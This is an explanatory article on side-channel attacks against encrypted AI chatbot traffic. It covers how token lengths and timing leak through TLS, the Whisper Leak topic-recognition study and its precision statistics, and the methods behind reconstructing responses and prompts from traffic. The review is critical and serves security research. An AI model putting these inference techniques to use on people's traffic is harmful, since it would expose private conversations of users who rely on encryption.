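# Side-Channel Leakage from the Network Traffic and System Behaviour of Confidential AI Workloads

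## What encrypted AI traffic shows, and to whom

Side-channel leakage is the escape of information about a secret through a system's behaviour, such as how long it takes, how much it sends and which parts of a machine it uses. AI services leak information this way even though they encrypt their traffic, because encryption hides the words of a question and its answer but not the size and arrival time of each message. Computing the answer also leaves traces in the processors, memory and links involved. Researchers have used these traces to guess the topic of a private conversation, reconstruct parts of its text, identify which model or software agent someone is using, and learn facts about the serving system. Drawing such inferences from the size, timing, direction and number of messages, without decrypting them, is called traffic analysis.

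### One question and its answer

Suppose a user asks an AI system, "What is the weather like in San Francisco?" The user's device encrypts the question and sends it to the provider's server. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a language model processes as single units. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, computing each token from the question and the answer so far, until the answer is complete.

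Chat services usually stream their answers, sending small pieces as the model produces them instead of waiting for the whole answer, so that the user can start reading sooner. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Streaming messages* includes a sample reply in which the server sends the line "Okay, let's check the weather for San Francisco, CA:" in thirteen pieces, beginning with "Okay", a comma, " let", "'s" and " check". Each piece is wrapped in the same formatting text, so the messages differ in length only as the pieces do. Including spaces, the pieces are 4, 1, 4, 2, 6, 4, 8, 4, 4, 10, 1, 3 and 1 characters long. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* describes a similar stream of chunks.

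A piece can contain several tokens. In another sample on Anthropic's page, " the current weather in New York City for you" arrives as one message of 45 characters. Sending several tokens together, or batching, makes the lengths of individual tokens harder to infer, but an observer can still see the sizes of the groups and the gaps between them.

Those gaps (inter-arrival times) also carry information. They depend on the model's size, the hardware, the server's load and the network route, as well as on shortcuts such as speculative decoding, in which the main model checks several quick guesses at the next tokens together. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026) collects three papers, two of which exploit such shortcuts.

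After that first line of the weather exchange, the model outputs a request for a tool, in this case a program that looks up the forecast. The user's software runs the tool and sends the result back, and the model resumes. An AI agent, a system that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, repeats this cycle many times. Each cycle adds a burst, which is a run of packets in one direction, followed by a burst in the other direction. The pattern of bursts follows the course of the agent's work.

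### Why encryption leaves length in view

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web addresses, protects the connection between the user and the server. It divides the traffic into records and encrypts each one separately. The usual ciphers generate a stream of random-looking bits from the secret key and combine it with the message bit by bit, so the output is as long as the input. CryptoSys, a maker of encryption software, describes the output of one common cipher, AES-GCM, as a ciphertext of exactly the original length together with a separate tag, which lets the receiver detect tampering. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, their experiment on recognising conversation topics from traffic, write the rule as

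size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. In the current version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, an unpadded record under AES-GCM has a C of 17 bytes: one byte for the type of content and 16 for the tag. If the formatting wrapper takes up *w* bytes, the record with "Okay" is *w* + 4 + 17 bytes long and the record with the comma is *w* + 1 + 17. An observer can learn *w* by putting a question to the same service. Subtraction then gives 4, 1, 4, 2, 6 and so on, provided that the server gives each piece a record of its own and adds nothing to it. The observer does not even have to estimate the length of a record, because the header in front of it gives that number unencrypted.

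None of this breaks the cipher, which still stops an attacker from reading what a record contains. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the latest text of TLS 1.3 in July 2026. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) states in its introduction that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Hiding length takes extra bandwidth with any cipher. To make a comma look as long as " Francisco", for example, the sender has to transmit at least ten characters' worth of data. How much extra bandwidth is acceptable depends on the application, so it can't be decided in a general-purpose protocol.

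TLS 1.3 lets a sender pad content with zeros before encrypting it, so that an observer cannot tell from a record's length how much of it is content. A sender may also transmit records with no content to hide periods of inactivity. Both measures are optional, and the standard does not specify a padding policy. In an appendix on traffic analysis, the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* states that TLS has no specific defence against inference from length and timing, and that robust defences will probably slow transmission and increase its volume. Slower transmission is a particular drawback for a service that streams in order to feel fast.

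### Confidential workloads and the hardware that protects them

A confidential AI workload is an AI computation that someone wants to keep at least partly secret. The secret may be a user's prompts and the model's answers, the model's design, or its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. It may also be an agent's task, or the method, scale or existence of a training run. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, adds retrieved documents, stored conversation history, agents' passwords and keys, and the messages between agents. These secrets are worth distinguishing because a trace that identifies a model may reveal nothing about the conversation.

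TLS protects data only on the way to the server, because the server has to decrypt a question to answer it. Confidential computing protects the data while the server processes it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that encrypts a computation and isolates it from the machine's operator. Even the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, cannot read the protected memory. Before sending any secret, the user's software can require remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of which code is running and on what platform. The user's software then checks this evidence against what it expects.

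Confidential computing products differ in how much they protect. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor, where a large model's weights and intermediate results usually sit. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market-research firm IDC, in which 18% had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

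Manufacturers' formal threat models, which set out the attacks a product should withstand, mostly leave out side channels. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares Intel TDX, AMD SEV, Arm CCA and IBM PEF, and marks architectural side channels as out of scope for all four. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu et al., 2025) argues that this exclusion shifts the work of defence to application developers, whose available remedies are either too narrow or too slow. The paper's toolkit measures leakage on AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD did not dispute that the leakage exists, but in a notice also titled *SNPeek* it classed every side-channel technique in the paper as already known, documented and outside its published threat model.

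That answer is consistent, but a customer who reads "confidential" in the ordinary sense gets less protection than the word suggests. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. A TEE does not by itself change network traffic, so records that leave a protected machine have the same lengths as records from an unprotected one unless the software inside pads them.

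### Five observers

How much information leaks depends on the observer's position. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, treats the operator of a machine and another tenant on the same machine as separate adversaries. Three more are needed to account for the evidence on AI workloads.

**The on-path observer** can record the encrypted traffic between two parties without altering it. An internet provider is in this position, as is a government agency with access to the provider's equipment or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write everything that their simulated observer holds as a list:

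F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, for i = 1 to n

Here tᵢ is the time of packet i, sᵢ its size and dᵢ its direction. This simulated observer is weaker than a real internet provider, who can also read the network addresses on each packet and often tell from them which company's service a customer is using. IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* specifies a newer extension that aims to make connections to servers within one group indistinguishable, but it does not disguise the sizes and times of the answers that follow. The simulated observer is also stronger than a real one in one way, because Pouryousef and colleagues assume that it knows where each interaction begins and ends, which someone watching a busy household or office would have to work out.

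**Another customer** of the same AI service can look for leaks without intercepting network traffic, by sending prompts from an ordinary account and timing the replies. This observer cannot see other people's packets and can only learn from what the service shares among its customers. The main example is a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server can skip work when a prompt begins like an earlier one. An unusually quick reply suggests that somebody has recently sent the same opening words.

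**Another tenant** rents part of the physical machine that runs the victim's computation, since cloud companies routinely divide one computer among several customers. Isolation stops tenants from reading each other's memory directly, but they may still compete for the processor's caches, the memory bus or the links between chips. A tenant's program can time its own operations to detect when another tenant is using the same component and how heavily. The tenant does not control the hypervisor, which limits what it can measure and how precisely.

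**The host operator** has that control. MITRE includes in this category both a malicious insider at the cloud company and an outsider who has gained privileged access. The operator needs no side channel against an ordinary virtual machine, because the hypervisor can read its memory. In a TEE that memory is encrypted, but the operator can still decide when the protected program runs, interrupt it, and follow parts of its access pattern, the sequence of memory locations it touches. The operator also handles the machine's network traffic, and so sees what an on-path observer at that end would see. Attacks on confidential virtual machines rely on this access. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation does not identify who operates the host, so users end up trusting a cloud provider without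 hardware evidence that the provider is running the machine.

**The inspector** observes the traffic with permission. An auditor, for example, may want to check that a data centre is running the kind of work its owner declared, without seeing the owner's model or its customers' conversations. The inspector uses the same signals as the other observers, but the limits of those signals are useful here because the inspector should learn one agreed fact and as little else as possible. However, an owner with something to hide has a motive to shape the traffic so that it looks innocent.

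### Website fingerprinting and the laboratory problem

Traffic analysis is far older than AI; Packt's *Record padding*, a textbook chapter, counts it among the oldest attacks on communication. The closest precursor to the AI experiments is website fingerprinting. An attacker visits a list of websites many times, records the encrypted traffic, trains a classifier on the recordings, and then uses it to identify the site someone else is visiting. This works to a degree even over Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide who is talking to whom. Early attacks relied on features that researchers chose by hand, such as total bytes in each direction; later ones used neural networks that learned from the raw sequence of packets, and scored higher. Other researchers then tested the attacks on actual traffic, under changing network conditions, and against defences that adapt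 to the attack. As Pouryousef and colleagues recount, high accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to realistic settings, partly because many experiments assume a closed world, in which the right answer is always on the attacker's list. Pouryousef and colleagues' own AI benchmark also assumes a closed world, so its results may not carry over either.

### How to read a classifier's score

A classifier that detects a topic gives each recording a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that trigger an alarm. The two can differ greatly when true cases are rare.

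Take an observer who records 100 conversations on a forbidden topic among a million others, the ratio of 10,000 to 1 that McDonald and Bar Or use for their projections. The classifier catches 90 of the 100, so recall is 90%. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other conversations, which makes 10,000 false alarms. Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. Its plain accuracy is about 99%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that never raised an alarm would reach 99.99%. If the observer raises the threshold until the classifier catches only 10 of the 100 and flags nobody else, recall falls to 10% and precision rises to 100%. An authority with few investigators would much prefer the second setting. At this ratio the general relation is

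precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes a classifier's precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, and a perfect score is 1. If a test contains ten conversations, two of them on the topic, the classifier might rank those two first and third. A threshold that flags only the top conversation gives 50% recall at 100% precision, and one that flags the top three gives 100% recall at 67% precision. Each half of the recall is weighted by its precision, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. In a large test, random ranking scores roughly the share of true cases, which is 0.5 if they make up half of the recordings and 0.0001 if they are one in 10,000. An AUPRC from an evenly mixed test therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would perform when conversations on the topic are rare.

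Experiments with several possible labels, such as ten different models, often report balanced accuracy, which is the average recall across the labels. Random guessing among ten labels gives about 10%.

How much a perfect precision score means also depends on the size of the test. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 10,000 background conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with a recall of 10% and 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation, precision could be as low as 3%.

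## Experiments on commercial chatbots: recognising the topic of a conversation

The main experiment on topic recognition in commercial services is Whisper Leak, published by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft in November 2025. It tested whether an on-path observer could pick out conversations on one chosen subject from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted answers. Each of its 28 targets was a model hosted by a particular company, so GPT-4o mini appears twice, once from OpenAI and once from Microsoft's Azure cloud. On more than half of these targets, a classifier separated the chosen subject from everything else almost perfectly. Its performance in real traffic is much less certain. The subject is rare there, so the classifier would need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, and the test was too small to measure such a low rate.

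### A hundred ways to ask one question

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, among them "Is money laundering illegal?", "Is it a no-no to launder money?" and "How has legislation evolved to combat money laundering?", and sent each version to every service 100 times. For the background, they sent each service 11,716 unrelated questions once each, taken from a public collection of Quora questions on subjects such as rainbows, coding bootcamps and cell division. This made up to 21,716 conversations per service, slightly fewer where a provider's content filter blocked some background questions.

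Sending the same question 100 times could let a prefix cache speed up the repeats, and a classifier might then learn to spot cached replies instead of the topic. To prevent this, McDonald and Bar Or inserted extra spaces at random places in every question, including the background ones, so that no two queries were identical. They also shuffled the order and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 1.0 so that the answers would vary.

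McDonald and Bar Or sent the queries from rented cloud machines running tcpdump, a standard program for recording network traffic. They gave the classifiers only the sizes of the TLS records in each answer and the times between them. In a December 2025 podcast interview, they said that collecting the data for a single model took about a week on one machine.

McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier. LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, received the sizes and gaps as one long row of numbers. An LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, processed them in order. The third was an adapted DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on English text. For this model, they sorted the sizes and the gaps into 50 bins each, gave every bin its own invented word, and trained the model to classify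 the resulting strings of words. Each classifier used sizes alone, gaps alone, or both, which gives nine attacks per service.

For the test, the researchers held back 20 of the 100 phrasings, with all their repetitions, so that the classifier was tested on wordings absent from its training data. They did this five times with a fresh draw of phrasings and reported the median score. This precaution is sensible but limited, because many of the phrasings are nearly identical. The list contains "Is the method of money laundering illegal?" and four versions that replace "method" with "act", "system", "operation" or "scheme". A chatbot presumably answers all five in much the same way. The scores therefore measure how well a classifier recognises one kind of answer, which is narrower than a topic. For example, a question about how investigators caught a particular bank is also on the topic, but hardly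 anything on the list resembles it.

Some informal evidence on near misses comes from the same interview, in which Bar Or described live trials that the paper leaves out. The classifier did not flag questions about money or about laundering machines, but it did flag questions about money laundering, often becoming confident before the full answer had arrived. McDonald took this as a sign that the classifier had learned more than the total length of an answer.

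### Which services leaked most

The table gives AUPRC scores for eight of the 28 services. Each score is the highest any of the three classifiers reached with that input. The last column gives McDonald and Bar Or's estimate of how many tokens the service sent per message.

| Service | Best attack | Sizes alone | Gaps alone | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
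| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (Azure) | 93.4% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 55.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 services exceed 98%, but their results table shows only 12 above that level. The thirteenth stands at exactly 98.0%, and the seventeenth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, at 97.1%. A separate table lists 17 services with perfect precision, so they may have mixed up the two counts. SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* repeated this small error and also substituted a different measure, reporting that 17 models allowed "over 98% accuracy".

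On the most exposed services, record sizes alone were almost enough to identify the topic, and adding the gaps between records changed little. In the published scores, combining the two gained more than three points on only one service, Claude 3 Haiku, where each input alone reached about 80% and the two together 91.2%. Bar Or nevertheless said in the interview that the combination had been surprisingly effective on all models. On the three Gemini models, the gaps were more useful than the sizes. Google batches heavily, which leaves the observer mostly with the timing of the answer. Sizes alone were also less reliable across the whole set than the paper suggests. It gives the LSTM's average on sizes as 97.1%, but the mean of the 28 listed scores is about 89%.

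Batching does not explain all the differences between services. Alibaba's models sent more than four tokens per message, yet the attack still scored 99% against them, which McDonald had not expected. Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token per message, like the most exposed services, but the attack scored only 77.5% against it. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that resistant models may differ in architecture or use heavier batching, but their own token estimate seems to rule out heavier batching for Nova Pro. The attack scored about five points lower against GPT-4o mini on Azure than at OpenAI, although both offer the model under the same name, so the leak appears to depend on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself.

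McDonald and Bar Or ran two further tests on Azure's GPT-4o. For the first, they collected 121,111 conversations, with 9.4 background conversations for every target conversation. All three classifiers improved as they trained on more of this data, and DistilBERT improved the most. The second test varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Scores were slightly lower at high temperatures, but the difference between the lower and upper halves of the range could be due to chance (p = 0.0986), so raising the temperature does not seem to offer much protection.

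### What "100% precision" rests on

Very few chatbot conversations are about money laundering, so a classifier's precision depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. If 100 of a million conversations are on the topic, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 20% gives 20 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 2%.

Whisper Leak's most alarming result appears to be an exception to this arithmetic. With 10,000 background conversations for every target one, McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision at 5–20% recall for 17 of the 28 services, and for eight of these, precision is still 100% at 50% recall. Microsoft's blog post on the attack described this as "no false alarms".

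The precision figures for 10,000 background conversations per target conversation are projections, since no test used that ratio. McDonald and Bar Or measured a false-alarm rate on a much smaller and more evenly mixed test set, then calculated the precision it would give at 10,000 to 1. If a classifier raises no false alarms in the test, its measured rate is zero and the calculated precision is 100% at any ratio. The value of the result therefore depends on how many background conversations the test contained, which the paper does not state. Read literally, its description of the data split puts every background question into training or validation, which would leave none for the test.

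The published precision figures allow one to work the number out. Four services show a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. With the formula from the previous section, that corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,350. A fifth of 11,716 is 2,343, and a fifth is also the share of the target phrasings that McDonald and Bar Or held back. So the likely explanation is that the test contained about 2,343 background conversations and that the classifier raised a false alarm on exactly one of them:

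0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 1/2,343) = 0.105

Other entries fit the same assumption.

| False alarms among 2,343 | Precision at 50% recall | Services with this published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2 |

Of the other two services in the group of 17, one has 3.2%, which lies between the values for three and four false alarms. The other, Llama 4 Scout, has 0.2%, which would require about 60 false alarms. The AUPRC scores also suggest the same test size. Twenty phrasings sent 100 times each make 2,000 target conversations, which is 46% of 4,343. Random ranking would therefore give an AUPRC of about 46%, and DistilBERT scored between 46.3% and 46.6% on three services where it could learn nothing from the gaps.

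At this ratio, a test of this size cannot produce an intermediate precision such as 60%. At 20% recall, for example, precision is 100% if the classifier raises no false alarms and about 4.5% if it raises one. This explains the sudden drops in the published figures. Precision for Claude 3 Haiku falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall, which is the drop that one false alarm would cause.

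"100%" therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of about 2,343 background questions. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%, and precision at 20% recall could be as low as 1.5%. Even if the five trials had together covered all 11,716 background questions without a false alarm, the lower limit on precision would be only about 7%. To establish a precision of even 50% at 20% recall, an experimenter would need to show that the classifier raises fewer than one false alarm in 50,000 conversations, which would require testing about 150,000 with no false alarms. The larger collection from Azure's GPT-4o held roughly 109,000 background conversations, which would have narrowed the range considerably, but McDonald and Bar Or report only AUPRC scores for it.

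The same data are stronger evidence that the attack would work against someone already under suspicion. Suppose a suspect has ten conversations on other subjects for every one on the target topic. With a recall of 20% and the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test results, 0.13%, precision is about 94%. At 100 to 1 it is about 61%. A classifier can therefore be good enough to help confirm a suspicion about one person even if it would produce too many false alarms in a search of a whole population.

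### More data and repeated alarms

McDonald and Bar Or do caution that the projections extrapolate from the test set to extreme imbalance, that real traffic may differ, and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Microsoft's blog post likewise describes the precision figures as limited by the volume and diversity of the data. Neither gives a range of uncertainty, and a reader who sees a column of 100% entries is unlikely to guess that the range extends down to 1.5%.

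Website fingerprinting researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, a 2018 paper, reports that earlier studies had discussed the neglect of base rates without trying to resolve it. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, follow a stricter rule. When a classifier raises fewer than ten false alarms in a test, they calculate an upper limit for the false-alarm rate and report the resulting precision. They mostly evaluate attacks at a ratio of 10 to 1, because every classifier's precision falls sharply when the background is much larger.

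McDonald and Bar Or also argue that their results are a lower bound on what an adversary could do, because a real observer could collect more training data, build better classifiers, follow longer conversations, and wait for several suspicious conversations from the same user before acting. They acknowledge that varied traffic and network noise would weaken the attack. The argument is reasonable as a claim about the technique, but it does not support the projected precision, which is already at its maximum and cannot improve.

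More training data can reduce false alarms, as Shadbeh and colleagues found with Tor traffic. They increased the number of background recordings used to train one classifier from 2,000 to 20,000. With recall held at 90%, its false-alarm rate fell from about 0.8% to about 0.2%. But when negatives outnumber positives by 10,000 to 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% still gives a precision of only about 4%.

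Waiting for repeated alarms could help much more. Suppose an observer uses the classifier with 20% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and each user has five conversations. A user who asks about the target topic in all five has a 26% chance of setting off at least two alarms, compared with about one in 100,000 for a user who never asks about it. With 10,000 innocent users for every target, an observer who acts only on two alarms would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 2% for a single alarm. This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. They may well not, since a law student or an accountant could ask innocent questions with similar answers every week and set off the alarm each time. McDonald and Bar Or did not test repeated observation, so the size of the gain in practice is unknown.

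### Other topics, networks and models

Microsoft's blog post warns that oppressive governments could target conversations about protests, banned material, elections or journalism, but Whisper Leak tested none of these topics. The legality of money laundering is a convenient test topic because it invites a fairly standard answer, whereas "political dissent" covers a far wider range of questions and answers. Drawing the background questions at random from Quora also made the task easier, because few of them are likely to concern the legality of other financial crimes, which a classifier would be most likely to confuse with the target.

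*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also reconstructs text, provides the best evidence on topics other than money laundering. The researchers collected 10,000 samples each of medical and legal conversations and trained classifiers to identify their topics, with about 90% accuracy. Some topics were quite specific, such as whether a question about a legal document concerned its severability clause, which says what happens to the rest of a contract if one part is invalid. This suggests that money laundering is not unusually easy to recognise. But the classifiers chose among known topics within one field, so the result does not show how often they would raise false alarms on ordinary conversations about other subjects. A 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues has the same limitation. They used models they had downloaded and run themselves, and a classifier identified which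 of six broad categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy.

McDonald and Bar Or also recorded traffic under more controlled conditions than ordinary use. They sent single questions from cloud machines through providers' interfaces for software developers, and recorded each answer separately. A person at home uses a website or an app, which may package the same answer differently, and connects over Wi-Fi alongside other traffic. People also ask follow-up questions. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to leak more, which is plausible, but a conversation that wanders between subjects might instead be harder to label.

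A change of network could matter most for classifiers that depend on timing. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained website-fingerprinting attacks on recordings from Australia and tested them on recordings from Canada, the attack that used only the direction of the traffic still found 92% of the target pages. An attack that relied heavily on timing found 3%, compared with 97% when it was trained on recordings from both countries. These recordings were of Tor traffic, which differs from a chatbot's because Tor sends data in cells of equal size. If the comparison holds at all, size-based attacks on services such as Mistral's should lose less accuracy after a change of network than timing-based attacks on Gemini. McDonald and Bar Or tested their classifiers only on the network they trained them on.

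Classifiers also become less reliable over time. In Shadbeh and colleagues' study, the direction-only attack's recall fell from 95% to 58% within six months as the websites changed. Providers replace their models often, and a new model or message format can alter every length and time gap in an answer's traffic. Bar Or said in the interview that an adversary might need a separate classifier for each target model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that staff run without permission, lists this among the drawbacks of traffic analysis, along with the need for a recording point on the network path and results that are only probabilities.

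Retraining takes about a week of machine time per model, so a government could do it, and a determined individual probably could too. Bar Or also pointed out that an adversary can record traffic now and train a classifier later. This works only if the adversary can still query the old version of the service or collected labelled examples at the time.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Whisper Leak on the commercial models of 2026. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) still cites the original 28-model result as evidence that traffic reveals topics. The closest thing to a replication is in the original paper, where McDonald and Bar Or recorded new traffic from Azure's GPT-4o mini for a later trial of a countermeasure. Without the countermeasure, LightGBM scored 97.5%, compared with 91.3% in the main experiment. The two runs may have mixed target and background conversations differently,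 so the scores are not strictly comparable, but both clearly show the leak. All of the paper's recordings predate the fixes that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed between August and October 2025.

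## Experiments that rebuild the text of a conversation

Two research groups have tried to recover the wording of conversations from encrypted traffic, rather than just the topic. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) reconstructed chatbot answers from the lengths of their tokens, and about a quarter of the opening sentences came out close to the original wording. NetEcho, the 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, reconstructs the user's question as well as the answer, and it partly works even when a service sends several tokens at a time. Both attacks extract real information, but it is harder to say how much, because both groups rely heavily on a score for general resemblance. A reconstruction can closely resemble the original and still get a crucial name, dose or sum wrong.

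### From record sizes to token lengths

Weiss and colleagues illustrate their attack with a user who asks whether a rash is contagious. The assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash." The table gives the length of each token, counting the space before a word, and the size of the encrypted record carrying it. The record sizes include an assumed overhead of 117 bytes, with 100 for formatting and 17 added by TLS 1.3.

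| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Record size if each token travels alone | 118 | 122 | 122 | 125 | 123 | 122 | 122 | 118 |
| Record size if each message repeats the answer so far | 118 | 123 | 128 | 136 | 142 | 147 | 152 | 153 |

If each token is sent separately, subtracting 117 from each size gives the token's length, as in the weather example. An observer who has not inspected the service's messages can estimate the overhead by assuming that the smallest record holds a single character, which here gives 118 − 1 = 117. The ChatGPT and Copilot services that Weiss and colleagues tested used the cumulative format in the last row. With this format, the observer subtracts each size from the next, which cancels the overhead for every token except the first.

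The lengths rule out nearly every English sentence but still leave a huge number. For example, "I need some details about your rash," "I need more details about your debt" and "I know many farmers plant corn here" all fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 English nouns of four letters and 905 of five, so even "She has a ___ and a ___" has nearly 800,000 completions when the blanks have four and five letters. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, compared the task to solving a paragraph-long *Wheel of Fortune* puzzle with no letters showing. In an article carried by Ben-Gurion University, he told an interviewer that language models can solve such puzzles "given enough examples from other games".

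### How a language model chooses among the candidates

Those examples matter because the candidates are not equally likely. If T is the observed sequence of lengths and R is a possible answer, then

P(R | T) is proportional to P(R) if the tokens of R have the lengths T, and is 0 otherwise.

P(R) is the probability that a chatbot would write R. For example, chatbots often ask for more details but seldom open with a remark about farmers and corn. A model can learn P(R) by training on a chatbot's past answers.

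Rather than calculate this formula directly, Weiss and colleagues trained T5, a small language model suited to translation, to translate lengths into English, with an invented word for each length. They took the first answers from about 570,000 dialogues in UltraChat, a public collection of AI conversations, set aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for the test, and trained on the rest. T5 is not constrained to match the lengths exactly, so it sometimes produces a fluent sentence that fits imperfectly. In one case it produced "weight loss" where the original had "mental focus", which is one character longer.

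The observer must first split a long answer into sentences. A token of length 1 is almost certainly punctuation, because even the word "a" comes with a leading space, which makes its length 2. The software therefore splits the answer at every token of length 1 and joins any piece shorter than ten tokens to the next. One copy of T5 reconstructs the first segment. A second copy reconstructs each later segment using the previous guess as context, so a sentence about itch cream makes another sentence on that topic more likely. Each copy generates several candidates and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability.

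T5 inferred the topic of 53% of opening segments when it was trained on the target chatbot's own answers, but only 5% when it was trained on ordinary web pages. A baseline language model that was not trained on this task did so for 0.07%.

### What the figures 27% and 53% count

Weiss and colleagues reported in an abstract published in August 2024 that they had accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Both figures are for only the opening segment of each response, roughly the first sentence. The results for whole responses are considerably lower.

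| Result on 10,000 test answers | Opening segment | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Topic inferred (similarity above 0.5) | 52.78% | 38.00% |
| Accurate reconstruction (similarity above 0.9) | 27.05% | 8.83% |
| Every character correct | 12.85% | 1.05% |

Similarity here means cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

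Some later papers instead quote 29% and 55%, which come from the March preprint of *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). For the published version, the researchers removed test prompts that shared all their words, or their first eight words, with a prompt in the training data, so the published figures are the ones to cite.

Openings are easier to reconstruct because chatbots begin with stock phrases, but a perfect copy of a phrase such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal experience or emotions" reveals almost nothing about the user. Other openings restate the question, which can reveal its topic. T5 exactly reproduced the first line of one answer, "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include". Weiss and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of opening, so it is hard to say how many of the accurate reconstructions would have harmed anyone.

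The main test also gave T5 perfect token lengths. On traffic from four live services, the attack inferred the topic of between 17.7% and 53% of opening segments. The lowest share was on OpenAI's developer API, where tokens arrived in pairs, and the highest was in its marketplace of customised chatbots. Copilot's share was 30% to 41%, depending on whether the service was grouping tokens at that time of day. For questions on subjects outside the training set, the success rate fell from 53% to 28%.

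Most of the affected providers changed their traffic within a month of hearing about the attack. Padding and batching have since made the 2024 method ineffective against services that conceal the length of each token. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on a newer attack against AI agents, describes the method as ineffective without that qualification, which is too broad because Zhang and colleagues still found single-token records in several kinds of chatbot.

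### NetEcho: searching for a similar conversation

NetEcho needs an observer who has access to the same application as the victim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a curious co-worker who monitors a public network. The observer first sends the application thousands of questions and stores each conversation with its traffic. NetEcho extracts from the traffic the number of tokens that arrive together, their length in characters, or both, depending on what the service reveals.

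When the victim's traffic arrives, a classifier predicts the topic, and a second program searches the stored conversations on that topic for those with the most similar traces. This program consists of two neural networks, one for traffic and one for text, which Zhang and colleagues trained together to place a conversation's traffic and its text close together in the same space. A language model on the observer's own machine then uses the retrieved conversations as examples to write a new answer in the same style. At each step, the software blocks or penalises words of the wrong length. For instance, if a record holds two tokens with a total of 11 characters, the software can keep "Hello" and " world".

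The answer's traffic contains no direct trace of the prompt, so NetEcho infers the prompt from its resemblance to others. A reasoning model receives the reconstructed answer and the retrieved prompts, ordered from least to most similar, and writes three new prompts that continue the trend. The observer sends these guesses to the real application and compares the resulting traffic with the victim's. Guesses that match better than the earlier examples join the stored collection, and the process repeats up to three times.

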